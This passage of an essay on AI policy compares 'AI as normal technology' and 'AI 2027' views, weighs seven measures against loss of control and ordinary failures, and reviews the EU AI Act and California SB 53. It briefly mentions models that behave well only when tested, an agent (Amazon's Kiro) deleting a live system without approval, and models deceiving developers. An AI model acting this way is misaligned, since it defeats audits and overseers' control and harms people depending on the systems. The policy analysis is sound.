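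Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher made a similar plea in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), asking people to judge how serious a risk is separately from the politics of who gains when everybody talks about it. They warned that the dispute could otherwise leave both kinds of risk unmanaged.

Opponents in this debate have agreed on quite a few specific measures. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk Magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. They all thought nobody should give current AI systems independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted outside audits, public reporting by AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and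 more technical expertise in government. They also believed that alignment was unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.

They also agreed that AI might remain unreliable. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. For anyone worried about the use of AI in benefits offices or power grids, a system that usually works but sometimes fails badly is a danger whether or not superintelligence follows.

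The two groups still disagree about what happens afterwards. *AI 2027* predicts that ordinary controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to keep helping. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which takes the *AI 2027* side, predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations irrelevant. If that happens, today's shared measures may be useful preparation but not nearly enough.

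Governments have begun to cover catastrophic risks and ordinary failures in the same documents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), has sections on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, on incident response, and on the resilience of society.

### Seven measures compared

Judging by the failures and break-ins of recent years, seven common proposals would help with different problems:

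| Measure | Infrastructure failure | Social harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Lets others fix the same fault | Reveals patterns that one victim can't see | Gives early warning of dangerous behaviour |
| Outside audits | Can find shared weak points | Can find bias and unlawful rules | Can find poor containment, but a deceptive model may pass |
| Manual override | Helps if operators have time | Lets staff reverse wrong decisions | Helps if people notice and the system can't get round it |
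| Limits on agents' access | Limits damage from mistakes and stolen passwords | Does little about biased scores | Helps a great deal with today's agents |
| Backup capacity | Keeps essential services going | Gives people another way to get help | Makes it easier to switch AI off |
| Liability | Rewards care if the cause is clear | Compensates victims | Loses force when damage exceeds a company's wealth |
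| Pause in training | Slows the arrival of better hacking tools | Does little about systems already in use | Gives researchers more time |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to defend to both sides. Anthropic found its break-ins only after OpenAI announced one, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach months late. Faster reports would have helped in both cases, and a public record of benefit errors might have exposed Robodebt sooner. But people can only report a problem once they notice it.

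Outside auditors could have noticed that Anthropic's test machines had internet access. Auditors could also have found that Robodebt's rules produced debts people didn't owe, as long as they could read the legal advice as well as the rules. But auditors are less likely to catch a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only during the test.

People can override a system manually only if they have enough time and understand what is happening. Spain's grid operators didn't have time to step in, and the Dutch civil servants who reviewed flagged applications had too little information. Automatic cut-offs can act faster than people, but they can also make a failure worse, as the relays that spread the 2003 blackout did.

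Limits on access would have stopped Amazon's Kiro from deleting a live system without approval. They would also make it much harder for an agent with stolen passwords to move from one computer to another. They would have done very little for Robert Williams, because the face-recognition software that led to his arrest had only the access it was supposed to have.

Backup capacity may be more useful against rogue AI than it looks, because it makes switching off an AI system less damaging. A hospital that can't run without its AI system will want to be almost certain something is wrong before switching it off, and by then it may be too late. If the hospital had enough spare staff and equipment to run for a week without the system, it could switch it off on suspicion. The same backup would help if the system merely broke down.

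Liability works best when victims can show who harmed them, as they eventually did with Robodebt, and less well when the cause is unclear, as in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. It also gives companies too little reason to prevent a disaster they could never pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

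A pause in training divides the two sides most clearly. It might reduce the danger from future models, but it would not remove Grok's existing ability to undress women in photographs, and it would not have prevented Robodebt, which involved no training. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assessed the July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the government to prepare for "pacing", and proposed a measure narrower than a general pause. The proposal would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into making AI safer, strengthening society's defences or spreading the use of existing AI.

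This would make a slowdown less expensive, and the think tank wants measures that are cheap or clearly useful even if the danger proves unlikely. One of its 23 recommendations is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. But spreading existing AI faster could increase the ordinary risks. If companies responded to a limit on research by putting unreliable systems into more hospitals and benefit offices, safety researchers might gain time while more of the people their critics want to protect were harmed.

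### Resilience or restriction?

The most serious conflict is over who may have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit and survive damage whatever causes it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend four kinds of policy:

1. Protect the foundations of democracy, including the free press and fair labour markets.
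2. Pay for research on AI risks, make developers of high-stakes systems more open, and hire more technical experts in government.
3. Build early warning systems, help defenders to use AI, and protect researchers and whistleblowers.
4. Encourage competition, including through open models, and divide oversight among several regulators.

They think governments should do the first three whatever happens to AI. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, because anybody can download and run an open model, and its makers can't take it back. They would still go ahead with the fourth cautiously and be ready to change course.

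People who fear superintelligence tend to prefer the opposite approach, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. Governments would restrict who can build powerful models, perhaps through licences, controls on chip exports or a ban on releasing open models. If only a few organisations have the technology, inspectors can watch them closely.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that too many people already know how to build capable models, and that falling costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. Restrictions would also leave more services depending on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, as when one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers worldwide. They call the tension between the two policies "inescapable", since defending against a superintelligence may require concentrating power, while defending against people who abuse AI requires spreading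 it out.

In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release can give defenders time to prepare. But they think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so the extra time is useful only if someone uses it to repair weak systems.

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need six months to install the fix. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, and attackers find the flaw immediately, hospitals are exposed for six months. If defenders get the model three months earlier, hospitals are exposed for three months. If the government also pays for enough technicians to halve the installation time, the exposure falls to zero, which neither measure would achieve alone.

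This works for software because defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaw. With an engineered virus, nobody could protect eight billion people in three months. The Institute for Progress warns that in some fields attackers may gain from new AI abilities before anyone can build a defence. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on measures that stop an attacker at a later stage, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials. These measures are worth having in any case, but if they are weak, there is a stronger argument for keeping the most dangerous biological abilities out of open models until the measures improve.

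The history of computer security partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. After the first internet worms, software companies learned to patch their products and pay people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict computers. But before these defences matured, teenagers could knock major websites offline. A society can accept a few years of broken websites in return for open technology, but it would be much less willing to accept a few years of engineered diseases while defences developed.

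Politics may favour restriction even where resilience would work better. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, whereas resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and utilities to spend money and cooperate for years. Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government is particularly bad at this. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) tries to make resilience more appealing by presenting it as part of how a country competes in AI, rather than as a burden of being careful.

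### What current laws cover

The European Union's AI Act addresses both kinds of risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps keep critical infrastructure safe and AI that helps decide who gets public benefits. Companies that make such systems will have to manage the risks, keep records and ensure that a person can oversee and stop the system. Separate rules require the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

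The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force less than a week before, as The National Law Review reported. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned.

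Critics could fairly complain that Europe has begun to police the most advanced models while people on benefits wait another 16 months for protection. But the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and businesses had complained about the cost, so the delay is not good evidence that fear of extinction caused it. It is also easier to start with the most powerful models because only a few companies make them. Still, the case shows that a law can include measures for both kinds of risk that take effect at very different times.

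Even without the delay, the high-risk duties would probably not have applied to Robodebt. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, and the royal commission described Robodebt's software similarly. The Act would be much more likely to cover the Dutch model, which learned from data. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such categories for a different reason. One benefits office may use AI both to read scanned forms and to accuse people of fraud. The Act partly addresses this by exempting some narrow procedural tasks.

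California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It deals mainly with catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody is hurt, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. It is therefore unclear whether the company would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

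High thresholds spare companies a lot of paperwork, and they make sense if the main danger is one enormous disaster. They are much less suitable for detecting accumulative risk. A regulator who heard only about the largest incidents could miss all 21 disruptions in the example of the weakening country and first learn of the problem when the blackout came.
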